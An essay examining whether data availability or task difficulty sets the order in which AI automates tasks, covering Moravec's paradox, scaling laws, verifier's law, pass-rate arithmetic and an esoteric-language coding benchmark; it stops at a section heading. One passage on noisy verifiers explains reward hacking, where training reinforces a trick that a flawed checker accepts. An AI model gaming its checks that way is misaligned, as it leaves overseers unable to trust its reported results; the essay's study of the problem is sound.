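# Does data availability rather than task difficulty set the order of automation?

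## What the claim says and what it competes with

The order of automation is the sequence in which AI systems become able to do the tasks that people do. Most people would have guessed a different order. AI systems now write software and prove new theorems, work that few people can do. Most adults learn to drive in a few months, yet engineers needed more than three decades to get from the first automated drives on motorways to driverless taxis. One explanation is the availability of data. On this view, AI first masters tasks that have plentiful records of good work or an easy, reliable way to check results, however hard people find those tasks. A forecaster who accepts this view will study a field's records and methods of checking results more than how much talent the work takes.

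The World Economic Forum's *Why AI is replacing some jobs faster than others* (August 2025) calls the belief that complexity sets the pace of automation "completely wrong" and argues that data does. Most people would call writing code harder than driving a car, yet AI got good at code first. It did so even though work on self-driving had started decades earlier, with Ernst Dickmanns's team having a Mercedes van drive itself along a German highway at 96 km/h in 1987, and companies such as Tesla and Waymo have since invested billions. The article attributes the difference to data. Language models train on the internet, which includes at least 28 million public code repositories on GitHub, while a newcomer to self-driving needs thousands of hours of varied road data and will still hardly ever see the rarest accidents. The claim is specific enough to be proved false, but two tasks can't establish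 a rule, and driving differs from coding in other ways, since a crash can kill someone while a programmer can usually just run a failed program again.

### Demonstrations and feedback

"Data" here can mean either demonstrations or verifiable feedback, and the two meanings lead to different predictions. Demonstrations are digitized records of people doing a task well, which a model can learn to imitate. Verifiable feedback is an easily obtained, reliable signal of whether an attempt succeeded, and a verifier is whatever produces that signal, such as a test suite, a proof checker or an answer key. The demonstration claim is that tasks with more demonstrations are automated earlier, and the feedback claim is that tasks with better feedback are. The strongest form of the feedback claim is called verifier's law. Novel writing has many good demonstrations, but no verifier can tell a good new novel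 from a bad one. A newly invented board game has no demonstrations because nobody has played it, but its rules determine who won.

Developers of language models supply the two ingredients at different stages, starting with pretraining. The model predicts each next piece of a very large body of text or other material, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the real continuation more probable. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and billions or trillions of examples. The model learns tasks from demonstrations in this material, and nobody has to tell it which task it is learning. For example, if the text contains a million bug fixes, the model has to predict what a competent programmer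 would do about a bug to predict the text well.

Reinforcement learning comes later and needs no example of a good answer. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the algorithm changes the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The score can come from people's preferences or, as is usual for maths and code, from a verifier. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the business for the research group Epoch AI, explain that the method works by comparing attempts at the same task, so the model learns nothing from a task on which every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds. Several interviewees wanted a pass rate (the share of attempts that succeed) of at least 2 or 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. At a pass rate of 2%, the chance of at least one success in 64 independent attempts is $1 - 0.98^{64}$, or about 73%. At a pass rate of 0.1%, the chance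 is about 6%.

This means the feedback claim is incomplete on its own. A perfect verifier doesn't help a model that never produces a right answer, and language models produce their first right answers mostly because of pretraining on demonstrations. Games are the exception, because a program that plays against itself always has an opponent of its own strength, and a game between two weak players still usually has a winner.

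Both claims are older than chatbots. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell (2017), in *What can machine learning do?*, listed eight criteria for tasks that suit machine learning. The second was a large digital data set of inputs paired with outputs, and the third was clear feedback with definable goals. They also saw that the difference matters, because a program that copies doctors' diagnoses of skin cancer may be no better than the doctors, but one trained on the results of later biopsies can beat them. Their other criteria fit the rival accounts better. The fourth excluded tasks that need long chains of reasoning based on common sense or background knowledge, and the eighth excluded tasks that need dexterity. The fourth no longer holds up well, because OpenAI, starting with o1, and then other developers trained models on maths and coding problems with checkable answers, and long reasoning became one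 of the things AI does well.

### Difficulty, evolution and money

A competing view is that AI masters tasks in order of their difficulty for people, measured by how long a skilled person needs or by how few people can do the task at all. This view does poorly across fields, as driving and coding suggest, but rather well within a field. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI?* describes how the testing organisation METR fits a curve for each AI model, relating its success rate on software tasks to the time people take over them. Models fail more often on the longer tasks, and a defender of the data claim has to explain that too. Long tasks may leave fewer complete records and take more work to check, or they may just be harder.

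Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, reversed the difficulty view in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He found it comparatively easy to make computers play checkers or take intelligence tests at an adult level, and difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He explained this pattern, known as Moravec's paradox, by evolution. Animals have had a billion years to get good at sensing and moving, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, so people do it badly and therefore overrate how hard it is. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan reprints the main passages in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026).

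In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, Erdil (2024) gives the evolutionary account a mechanism and adds data to it. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, which would take some 100 terabytes to write down, and Erdil puts the human genome at about 400 megabytes. Genes therefore can't specify each connection, but they can fix the brain's layout, its learning rule and some basic instincts, and a person has to learn the rest. Erdil then compares the brain's resources with those of AI systems. A brain performs the equivalent of $10^{14}$ to $10^{16}$ operations per second, so by the age of 30, after roughly a billion seconds, it has performed $10^{23}$ to $10^{25}$. Leading AI systems already use as much computation or more, and they train on far more data than anybody meets in a lifetime. If people are still better at some things, their learning algorithms for those things must be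 better. Evolution will have improved these algorithms most for skills that are both very old and very valuable for survival and reproduction, which is true of seeing and moving but not of algebra.

So two quantities count for Erdil: how much of a head start evolution gave people, and how far the data available to AI exceed what a person sees. In a follow-up, *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025), Erdil expects AI to reach human level first where its data advantage is largest and its algorithmic disadvantage smallest. The 2024 essay names four kinds of work that AI should partly or fully automate early:

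- the abstract parts of mathematics and science, including AI research, where the one obstacle was a shortage of good data
- software engineering, a new skill with abundant data
- novels, music and digital art, for the same reasons
- the parts of senior management that people can do remotely, though here Erdil expected severe data shortages, and thought that AI would make managers more productive rather than take their jobs

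Mechanics, plumbers and surgeons would come later.

Software and art can't show which half of the account explains the order of automation, because evolution and data predict the same result for them. Research and management are more informative, since both are young skills with thin records. AI's success in mathematics is hard to explain by the demonstration claim alone. But mathematics has unusually good verifiers, so the feedback claim explains that success as well as evolution does. Management has neither the records nor the verifiers. If AI came to run companies well while management still lacked both, that would be evidence for the evolutionary half.

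Erdil also offers the rule of thumb that, for equal training time, AI should master a task earlier when the gap between the median person and the best is wider, because long evolutionary selection narrows such gaps. When Erdil's essay appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader objected that Olympic gymnasts and professional basketball players move far better than the rest of us. Another replied that walking is an ancient skill and gymnastics is not. An untrained 30-year-old can perhaps cover a marathon in nine hours, about four and a half times the record, but no similar amount of extra time would let that person beat a chess champion. The reply works for walking, but it leaves a lot of room to decide afterwards which skills count as ancient. The rule also reverses one of the measures of human difficulty, since the fact that few people can do research mathematics is a reason to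 expect its automation late on the difficulty view and early on Erdil's.

Vision is the hard case for the evolutionary explanation. It is one of the oldest skills, yet Brynjolfsson and Mitchell report that error rates on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, fell from more than 30% in 2010 to less than 3% by 2017. The demonstration claim fits this improvement, and so does an explanation based on computing power. Narayanan dates the breakthrough to 2012 or 2013 and attributes its timing to the use of graphics chips.

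Another possible explanation is that AI gets good at whatever developers pay for. One founder told Barber and Denain that the labs pursue what is valuable and what is "quantifiable". A single training task for reinforcement learning typically costs $200 to $2,000, a replica of a website to practise on costs around $20,000, and Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion in a year on such environments. Investment is hard to separate from data because the money buys demonstrations and feedback. A field may be rich in data because a company first decided that the data was worth having. Driving is evidence against investment being the whole explanation, since progress took years despite billions in spending.

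### Which tasks to compare

Comparing these accounts requires choosing a set of tasks, and Narayanan argues that nobody has done this properly for Moravec's paradox. A real test would sample tasks, rate how hard each is for people and for AI, and plot the results. AI researchers have instead cited the tasks that interest them. Programmers deal with thousands of tasks that are easy for both people and AI, such as judging the brightness of an image or playing tic-tac-toe, but nobody remarks on them. Tasks that Narayanan lists as hard for both, such as picking hit songs, predicting stock prices and reading undeciphered scripts, attract little serious research. With both groups left out, the only tasks that remain are the paradoxical ones, which are easy for one and hard for the other.

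This effect can be strong. Suppose that 400 tasks are split evenly among the four combinations of easy or hard for humans and easy or hard for AI. Human difficulty then doesn't predict AI difficulty. But if we leave out the 200 boring tasks, which are easy for both or hard for both, every remaining task that is hard for humans is easy for AI, and vice versa. The essay *Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic* similarly argues that the two kinds of difficulty are not opposites but "just not particularly aligned at all".

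The data claim is open to the same objection. The World Economic Forum's examples are software and customer support, which are rich in data and automated early, and surgery and construction, which are poor in data and automated late. These again cover only two of the four combinations of data and timing, and the other two also occur. Predicting stock prices is on Narayanan's list of hard problems, although there are decades of records and every trading day shows whether a prediction was right. Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s without any examples to learn from, because programmers wrote the procedure down.

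A defender of the claim can answer both cases. Price records don't show anyone predicting prices well, and traders compete away whatever pattern there is. Multiplication falls outside the claim, which is about systems that learn. These answers are reasonable, but they come after the results are known, and the claim can't be refuted if its defenders may redefine "data" after every failed prediction. A fair test would count the records and estimate the effort needed to check results beforehand, using a list of tasks that AI researchers did not draw up. O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and their tasks, is the usual candidate, although a review by Epoch AI found very little agreement among existing attempts to score occupations for automation.

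Narayanan's own guess, offered only as a "maybe", is close to the feedback claim. AI in law may be limited by a lack of verifiers, since no system can write millions of legal arguments and immediately find out which were good, as a chess program can with its moves.

### Ability, automation and adoption

People who argue about the order of automation often mean different orders. Tasks can be ordered by when AI can do them at all, when it does them unsupervised, or when employers adopt it for them. The World Economic Forum's article starts with the first order, describing what AI can do in driving and computer work, but supports its argument with the third, citing adoption rates of around 60 to 70% for industries with good data and under 25% for some of the others.

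The difference between being able to do a task and automating it is mostly reliability. METR's best-known measure is the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time, and Epoch AI stresses that this length depends strongly on the success rate required. A model that succeeds half the time can do the task in some sense, but nobody would let it work unsupervised. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that accuracy scores hide this difference. They also ask whether an AI agent behaves the same way from run to run, copes with small disturbances, and fails in predictable ways.

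Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give an example in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Epic's tool for predicting sepsis seemed highly accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics for the sepsis. The same essay attributes the slow progress of self-driving cars to safety, which doesn't fit neatly under either data or difficulty. AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself and improving with each round. Self-driving cars went through a similar loop, in which better driving allowed more realistic trips and those trips yielded better data, but it took over two decades because each round had to be safe. The risk of harmful mistakes can therefore slow the supply of data as well as delay the point when the supervisor leaves.

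Adoption depends on many other things, including cost. MIT Sloan describes research estimating that, at the costs of the time, automation would be attractive for only 23% of the wages US workers earned from vision tasks. A small bakery could use a camera to check its ingredients, but somebody has to pay for the system. The data claim is about the first two orders, so hiring figures and adoption surveys are weak evidence for or against it.

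### What would count as evidence

The accounts overlap, but each of them sticks its neck out somewhere.

| Account | AI masters first | Would count for it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Tasks with the most records of good work | On the same problem, more examples bring success sooner | Early success where records are few; long failure where they are plentiful |
| Verifiable feedback | Tasks with a cheap, reliable check | A new verifier restarts progress after imitation has stalled | Equally fast progress where experts disagree about what a good result is |
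| Human difficulty | Tasks that take people little time, or that most people can do | Difficulty still predicts the order when data and checks are equal | Hard tasks with good data fall before easy tasks without |
| Evolution | Skills that are young in evolutionary terms | Old skills lag even with as much data as young ones | An old skill falls soon after the data arrive |
| Investment | Tasks on which developers spend most | Progress follows spending, whatever the data and checks | Years of heavy spending with little progress; new abilities that nobody paid for |

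Transfer, meaning improvement on one kind of task from training on another, makes every row harder to interpret. A model may do well on a task with very few records because a related task has millions. In that case, the demonstration claim holds up only if somebody can say in advance which tasks are related. Transfer also matters for investment, since a model may gain an ability that no developer meant to invest in.

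## What learning theory predicts

The demonstration claim has the most mathematics behind it, because researchers can measure how a model's errors shrink as its training data grow. During pretraining, a model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Its loss is a penalty, and the penalty is small when the token that really came next had a high probability. A scaling law is a formula for how the average loss falls as developers add data, computation or parameters (another name for the model's weights). Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, write the law for data, with the size of the model held fixed, as

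$$L(D) = E + B D^{-\beta}$$

Here $D$ is the number of training tokens, and $E$ is the irreducible loss, which remains however much data the model gets. Some loss is unavoidable because even perfect prediction leaves uncertainty about which of several sensible words a writer will choose. Researchers estimate $B$ and $\beta$ from experiments. For small language models trained on web text, Barkeshli and colleagues estimate $\beta$ at about 0.5. At that value, the part of the loss that data can remove halves each time the data quadruple, and cutting it to a tenth takes 100 times as much data.

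These diminishing returns matter for automation because jobs differ in how many mistakes they tolerate. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, argue that good accuracy may be fairly cheap, while going from good to nearly perfect can cost orders of magnitude more, so firms often do best to automate part of a task and leave the rest to people. Two tasks with equally rich data can therefore be automated years apart if one tolerates errors and the other doesn't.

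But the scaling law describes average loss over all text, not performance on individual tasks. The average could fall because the model gets slightly better at everything, or because it masters one task after another. To derive an order of automation from the law, we need a theory of how individual tasks contribute to the average.

### Skills in order of frequency

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, offer such a theory. They conjecture that predicting text breaks down into a long list of separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta. To continue "2534 + 7261 =", a model has to be able to add, and to continue a conversation between two physicists, it has to know some physics. The theory makes three assumptions:

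- A model either has a quantum or lacks it.
- Models learn the quanta in order of how much each one reduces the loss, which in the simplest version means how often the text calls for it.
- These frequencies follow a power law, so the $k$-th most common quantum is needed with a probability $p_k$ proportional to $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$, for some positive number $\alpha$.

To state the demonstration claim mathematically, suppose that a model must see $\tau$ examples that call for a quantum before learning it. A training set of $D$ examples contains about $D p_k$ that call for quantum $k$, so the model learns that quantum once $D$ reaches $\tau / p_k$. If $\tau$ is 1,000, a quantum that comes up once in 10,000 examples takes 10 million examples to learn, and one that comes up once in 10 million takes 10 billion.

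The rarest quantum that the model can learn from $D$ examples has a rank $n$ proportional to $(D/\tau)^{1/(\alpha+1)}$. The remaining reducible loss comes from the rarer quanta, whose total frequency is proportional to $n^{-\alpha}$. So the scaling law is a power law, with reducible loss proportional to $D^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$. The model learns each quantum suddenly, but there are so many quanta that the average loss falls smoothly.

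Michaud and colleagues conclude that forecasters could predict future capabilities by estimating how often a skill would help to predict the training text. This frequency can differ from the number of documents about a task. Addition, for example, helps to predict invoices, recipes and league tables, even though people don't write them to teach addition. A task with hardly any records of its own could therefore be automated early if it is made up of common skills. This lets the demonstration claim account for transfer, but it also makes the relevant frequency much harder to measure.

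One test of the theory used an artificial problem with 500 subtasks. In each subtask, a network had to determine whether a 100-digit binary string had an odd or even number of ones in three positions specific to that subtask. Subtask frequencies followed a power law. As the training set grew from 10,000 examples to 5 million, the networks learned more of the subtasks, roughly in order of frequency. They learned each one abruptly, while the average loss fell smoothly. Every subtask was the same puzzle with different positions, so difficulty can't explain the order. For the same reason, the experiment can't show what happens when rarer skills are also harder.

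Their evidence from real language models is weaker. They took 10,000 tokens that a small model predicted well and grouped those that would change the model's weights in similar ways, treating each group as a quantum. One group contained tokens that continue a numbered sequence. Group sizes fell off with an exponent of about 1.24, where the theory predicted 1.08, and they put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. The group sizes also relate to how often models use each skill, not to when they learn it.

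### Confirmation and revision

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence on timing in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens of mixed text, mathematics and code, and tracked its loss on individual tokens. The loss on a typical token stayed high for a while, dropped over a short stretch of training and then leveled off. The drop for a given token came at about the same point in runs with different random seeds, so the timing depends on the token rather than on chance. The model learned frequent tokens earlier than rare ones, as the quantization model predicts. But it also learned tokens it could predict from a few preceding words earlier than those that needed a long context. Wang and colleagues compare one property at a time, so we can't tell how much of the delay for rare tokens is due to rarity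 and how much to difficulty.

The model learned tokens from books, papers and general web pages first, then those from mathematics, and those from reasoning problems and code last. Programming was nonetheless among the first kinds of skilled work that AI took on. I think this is compatible with the data claim, because the order in which a model learns skills during one training run is different from the order in which AI takes over jobs. A model still learns the later skills if its developers have enough text to continue training, and for code they do.

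Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, tracked publicly released models' performance on 91 small tasks over the course of training. The tasks ranged from copying a word to multi-step arithmetic. For each pair of models, they compared the order in which the two reached a fixed accuracy on the tasks. The average rank correlation was 0.81, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relation. One model, Amber, was trained mostly on natural language and another, Crystal, on a mixture heavy in code, yet their orders correlated at 0.87. If the data mixture alone decided the order, these two orders should have differed more, although the most basic skills may be about equally common in both mixtures.

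Some of the 91 tasks combine others. Turning "run" into "RUNNING", for example, requires changing the word's grammatical form and then putting it in capitals. In 54 of 76 cases, the combined task emerged no earlier than its parts. So skills depend on one another, but the quantization model treats them as independent. Michaud and colleagues had listed this simplification among the model's limits.

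Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, build this dependence into the theory. At each step of training, the algorithm moves the weights in the direction that most reduces the average loss. Examples that need the same missing skill all push the weights the same way, so the total push is proportional to $p$, the share of examples that need it. How long the skill takes then depends on how far the weights have to move and how well the push is aimed, which they combine into one number, $\kappa$, the conditional complexity. The time to learn a skill is

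$$T \propto \frac{\kappa}{p}$$

If one skill is needed ten times as often as another but is twenty times as complex, it takes twice as long to learn. The complexity is "conditional" because it depends on what the network has already learned. For example, computing $x^8$ from scratch is hard, but a network that can already square a number only has to square three times in a row.

In toy problems of equal complexity, the network tended to learn more frequent tasks earlier, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and learning time. Minniti and colleagues then varied how often a combined task appeared relative to the simpler task it was built on. When the two were about equally common, the network learned the simpler one first. When the combined task was five times as common, the network mostly learned it directly, without the simpler one. So the data can affect whether a network learns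 a simpler task first, as well as how quickly it learns.

This revision includes difficulty as well as frequency, but $\kappa$ measures difficulty for a network, and the formula doesn't relate it to the hours a person needs. Erdil's evolutionary argument gives a reason why the two should differ for old skills such as seeing and walking. To predict the order of automation from the formula, a forecaster would have to estimate $\kappa$ before the results are known, or show that it varies much less than $p$.

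Two other revisions concern the pace of learning. The quantization model implies that loss falls more slowly with training steps than with model size. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) proposes a "domino" model, in which a network learns skills one after another at a steady rate. Loss then falls equally fast with steps and with size, which fits published results better, though the paper doesn't present the domino model as a full description. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) extends the quantization model to cases where text is scarce. It assumes that repeating text creates no new rare skills, so model size and the amount of distinct text both limit what a model can learn. If that is right, training longer on a field's few records can't make up for the shortage.

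A smooth scaling curve is not itself evidence that models learn in order of frequency. Barkeshli and colleagues trained small models to predict random walks on a network of about 8,000 points joined by random links. Nothing in the data followed a power law, but the loss still fell as a power of the amount of data. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) predicted the exponent for two collections of text without a list of skills, using only two statistics: how fast the correlation between tokens fades with distance, and how fast uncertainty about the next token shrinks as the context gets longer. The case for learning in order of frequency therefore rests on the studies that follow single tokens and tasks.

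### Verifier's law

The best-known statement of the feedback claim is an essay by the AI researcher Jason Wei (July 2025), *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. Many tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes a while to solve and moments to check, and it took teams of engineers years to build Instagram, but anyone can quickly see whether the site works. Verifier's law holds that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is "possible to solve and easy to verify". Wei breaks verifiability down into five conditions:

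1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scalability: many solutions can go through the check at once.
4. Low noise: the result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution.
5. Continuous reward: the check can rank solutions to the same problem, not just pass or fail them.

The reason for the law is that a model trained under these conditions can make many attempts and learn a lot from each. Wei thinks this is why AI has advanced much faster in the digital world than in the physical one. Some tasks fall far short of the conditions. For example, anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a second, but finding out whether it is good for people in general would take years.

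People can make a task easier to verify by doing some of the checking work in advance. An answer key makes answers to a competition mathematics problem trivial to check, and good tests do the same for solutions to a programming problem. The blog essay *Rethinking Verifiability* adds that, without the key, checking a bare answer to a competition problem is almost as hard as solving it. A key is enough for training, since the aim is a model that can then solve new problems. Checking a solution to a problem that nobody has solved before requires a method that works without knowing the answer, such as a proof checker. Answer keys also blur the line between demonstrations and feedback, because they are records of people's work, so a field that has kept its old questions and answers has material for building a verifier.

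Wei's evidence for the law is that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. But Wei also concedes that it would be hard for a benchmark that failed the first four conditions to become popular. The sample therefore contains hardly any hard-to-verify tasks, so we can't tell whether AI would have been slower to solve them. Narayanan found the same problem with Moravec's paradox.

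Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar claim a few months later in *Verifiability* (2025). In the 1980s, he wrote, the best predictor of whether computers would take over a task was whether a programmer could specify it as a procedure, as with typing or bookkeeping. Now, he argued, the best predictor is whether AI can practise the task. Practice requires an environment that can be reset between attempts, allows many of them and rewards them automatically. Without such an environment, AI has to rely on generalization from other tasks or on "weaker means like imitation".

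The following year, Karpathy expanded the claim into a rough formula, which multiplies verifiability by the attention that labs give a task in training, by data coverage and by economic value. The formula appears in Karpathy (2026), *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, which a language model wrote from a talk and Karpathy published. The talk uses the example of chess. GPT-4 was much better at it than GPT-3.5, and Karpathy attributes this largely to someone at OpenAI having added a lot of chess games to the pretraining data. The longer formula is probably closer to the truth but much harder to refute, because a defender can always blame one of the other three factors when a verifiable task lags.

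### The pass rate

Difficulty comes back into the feedback claim through the pass rate. Suppose that a model makes $G$ attempts at a task, that each succeeds with probability $p$ independently of the others, and that the verifier marks each one right or wrong. As Barber and Denain explained, a batch with identical marks teaches nothing. All the attempts succeed with probability $p^G$ and all fail with probability $(1-p)^G$. The batch therefore teaches something with probability

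$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

If a model passes a task 0.1% of the time, a batch of 16 independent attempts has about a 1.6% chance of including at least one success. At a pass rate of 30%, that chance is about 99.7%. The second task therefore gives a useful batch about 63 times as often, even if both tasks have perfect verifiers.

Larger batches don't solve this problem. When $p$ is small, the probability is close to $Gp$, so a batch with four times as many attempts is just under four times as likely to be useful. Whatever the batch size, the model needs about $1/p$ attempts for each success. At a pass rate of 0.001, that is 1,000 attempts, which may be practical if each takes a few seconds but not if each takes a day.

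Errors reduce success most on long tasks. If a model gets each step right 90% of the time and one mistake ruins the result, it completes a ten-step task on about 35% of attempts and a 65-step task on about 0.1%. Real agents can notice and repair some of their mistakes, so the decline need not be this steep. Still, this compounding may help explain why a task's difficulty for humans predicts AI failures rather well within a field but badly across fields. Software tasks, for example, have similar records and checks, and the longer ones have lower pass rates. The difference in records between software and plumbing can outweigh any difference in task length.

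Demonstrations help by raising $p$. A model that has read thousands of solutions to similar problems may start at 0.3, while one that hasn't would start at 0.001 or lower. Together, the two claims about data predict that tasks with both demonstrations and a verifier should be automated much sooner than tasks with only one, which neither claim predicts alone.

A developer can also get started with easier versions of a task and work up, if easier versions exist. A verifier that gives partial credit, in line with Wei's fifth condition, can score a near miss above a hopeless attempt even when every attempt fails. Wei notes that most benchmarks don't meet this condition, but suggests that averaging right-or-wrong marks over many examples gives a continuous score. That works only if some of the answers are right, because otherwise the average is zero.

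The formula is also symmetrical. A model that succeeds 99.9% of the time gives a useful batch as rarely as one that succeeds 0.1% of the time, because its failures are as rare as the other's successes. Further training on the same tasks therefore removes the last errors slowly, and whether anyone will let the system work unsupervised often depends on those errors.

### Noisy verifiers

So far the verifier has made no mistakes. Suppose instead that it passes every right answer but also 5% of the wrong ones. At a pass rate of 0.01, 10,000 attempts contain 100 right answers, which all pass, and 9,900 wrong ones, of which 495 pass. Only 100 of the 595 rewards, or about 17%, go to right answers. If $f$ is the share of wrong answers that pass, the share of rewards that go to right answers is

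$$\frac{p}{p + f(1-p)}$$

| Pass rate | Useful batches of 16, with a perfect verifier | Rewards that go to right answers, if 5% of wrong ones pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.6% | 2% |
| 0.01 | 14.9% | 17% |
| 0.1 | 81.5% | 69% |
| 0.3 | 99.7% | 90% |

A verifier that is tolerable for an easy task is nearly useless for a hard one. At a pass rate of 0.01, a verifier must accept no more than about one in 900 wrong answers for 90% of the rewards to go to right answers. Hard tasks therefore need a verifier that accepts a smaller share of wrong answers, although their answers often take more work to check.

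A noisy verifier can also make training seem to be going better than it is. At a pass rate of 0.01, false passes raise the share of batches containing both passes and fails from 15% to more than 60%, but most of the added differences in marks are errors.

The harm depends on which wrong answers the verifier accepts. If it accepts them at random, any given right answer still earns a reward more often than any given wrong one, and training can move slowly in the right direction. The harm is greater if the accepted wrong answers have something in common. Suppose 5% of the attempts use a trick that the verifier always accepts. The trick then earns five times as many rewards as correct answers do, and training will reinforce it. This is called reward hacking, and experimenters can measure it by deliberately giving a model a flawed verifier.

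### What "possible to solve" leaves open

The strength of verifier's law depends on what "possible to solve" means. If it means that a solution exists, the law is bold and may well be false. Anyone can check the factors of a huge number by multiplying them, for example, but that doesn't make the factors easy to find. If it means that current methods can find the solution, the law comes close to the tautology that AI will solve whatever AI can solve. If AI then failed for ten years at a task with an excellent verifier, a critic would call this a counterexample, but a defender could reply that the task wasn't possible to solve.

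The pass rate offers a way to define the terms in advance, so that predictions can be tested. A forecaster could measure how often a model succeeds before any training on the task, estimate how many attempts a developer can run, and predict success only where the expected number of correct answers is well above zero.

The definition of "easy to verify" can also be broadened to cover more tasks. In the 2026 talk, Karpathy says that almost everything can be made verifiable to some extent, and suggests using a council of language models to judge writing. Such a council would be fast and could score many texts at once. Whether its scores match quality closely enough has to be tested, and the calculations above show that the answer depends on how often the model being trained writes something good.

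Forecasts of market prices are easy to check, but the price on any one day depends mostly on things no forecaster could have known, so whether a forecast turns out right is weak evidence of whether it was good. Suppose a forecaster correctly predicts whether a share will rise or fall on 51% of days, where guessing would give 50%. Over $n$ days, the success rate varies by chance with a standard deviation of about $0.5/\sqrt{n}$. For the one-point advantage to be twice that size, $n$ has to be 10,000, which is about 40 years of trading. Following hundreds of shares at once helps, but not in proportion to their number, because shares tend to rise and fall together.

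Wei's fourth condition ruled this case out before anyone raised it as an objection, so it is a better defence than redefining "data" afterwards. It also rules out much of management. A company that enters a new market eventually learns whether it made money there, but it learns this only once, years later, and a recession or a rival's mistake may have affected the result more than the decision did.

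## Experiments that keep the problem fixed and change the data

Coding and driving differ in data, difficulty and the consequences of a mistake, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of data. A cleaner experiment poses the same problem in several forms, some with plenty of data and some with almost none. If a model solves the common form but fails on the rare one, the underlying problem can't be the cause, although the rare form may be harder to work in.

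### The same problems in obscure programming languages

In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) ran this experiment with code. They wrote 80 short programming problems, from adding two integers to finding the longest increasing subsequence of a list, and asked five leading models of the time to solve them in five esoteric languages, which people invent as jokes or puzzles rather than for work. Brainfuck has eight one-character commands, which move a pointer along a row of memory cells and change the numbers in them. In Befunge-98, execution moves around a two-dimensional grid. Whitespace ignores everything except spaces, tabs and line breaks, Unlambda has functions but no variables, and a Shakespeare program is written as the script of a play.

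Each of the five languages can express any algorithm that Python can, but people have published little code in them. Sharma and Chopra counted 684,596 repositories on GitHub tagged as Python, 2,028 as Brainfuck and 11 as Shakespeare. Python has about 340 times as many repositories as Brainfuck, the most common of the five, and more than 60,000 times as many as Shakespeare, the least common.

The models received documentation for the language and a description of the problem, and a program counted as a solution only if it passed all six tests. In Python, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 80 problems, and two open-weight models, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-235B, solved 79. In the five esoteric languages, scores ranged from 0 to 11.2%. GPT-5.4 scored highest, solving nine problems in Befunge-98 with up to five chances to revise each program after seeing what went wrong. No model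 solved a problem outside the easiest group of 20 in any esoteric language, and none solved any problem in Whitespace.

Showing the models three solved examples beforehand raised their scores by only 0.8 percentage points on average, which could easily be chance. *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages* (Wang, Amjith and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger gain for Pyth, a terse relative of Python. Accuracy rose from 16.67% to 30.82% when the researchers added solutions they had checked by hand to the prompt. Sharma and Chopra attribute the difference to Pyth's similarity to Python, which gives a model something to build on. A few examples seem to help more when the new task resembles one that already has millions of examples.

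### Rare or just awkward?

Esoteric languages are designed to be awkward. Adding two numbers in Python takes a plus sign. In Brainfuck, the program has to read each number as a string of characters, convert them to digits, carry between the digits and print the answer one character at a time. People would find that much harder too. So the task gets harder even though the problem stays the same, and Sharma and Chopra call the exotic syntax the more important of two causes of the low scores.

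In their appendix, however, they argue that difficulty alone doesn't push models down to single-digit scores. AI systems solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad and broke a 56-year-old record in matrix multiplication. Models also do well in Rust, which is less common than Python. When other researchers gradually made a mathematical test harder, accuracy fell gradually too, whereas it drops straight to zero on the harder esoteric problems.

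The olympiad results show that models can solve hard problems, but I don't think they meet the objection, because Brainfuck might stay laborious even for a model that had read a million Brainfuck programs. Rust is a better comparison, but its designers wanted people to use it, so it is less awkward than Brainfuck as well as having more public code.

The scores within the benchmark don't follow the amount of data either. Whitespace has 125 repositories and a best score of zero, while Befunge-98 has 86 repositories and the highest score of the five languages. I calculate a rank correlation of only 0.1 between the number of repositories and the best score, though five languages are too few to support a firm conclusion. When the paper explains why models make different errors in different languages, it groups Befunge-98 with the better documented languages and Whitespace with the scarcer ones,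 which contradicts its own counts.

Sharma and Chopra concede that a full causal claim would require inventing small languages with equally complex syntax and varying how much of each a model sees in training. One of the two researchers solved most of the problems in the esoteric languages using only the documentation and an interpreter, so the tasks are feasible. But Sharma and Chopra didn't measure how long people take, so the benchmark can't separate the demonstration claim from the difficulty view.

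### What happened when the models got tools

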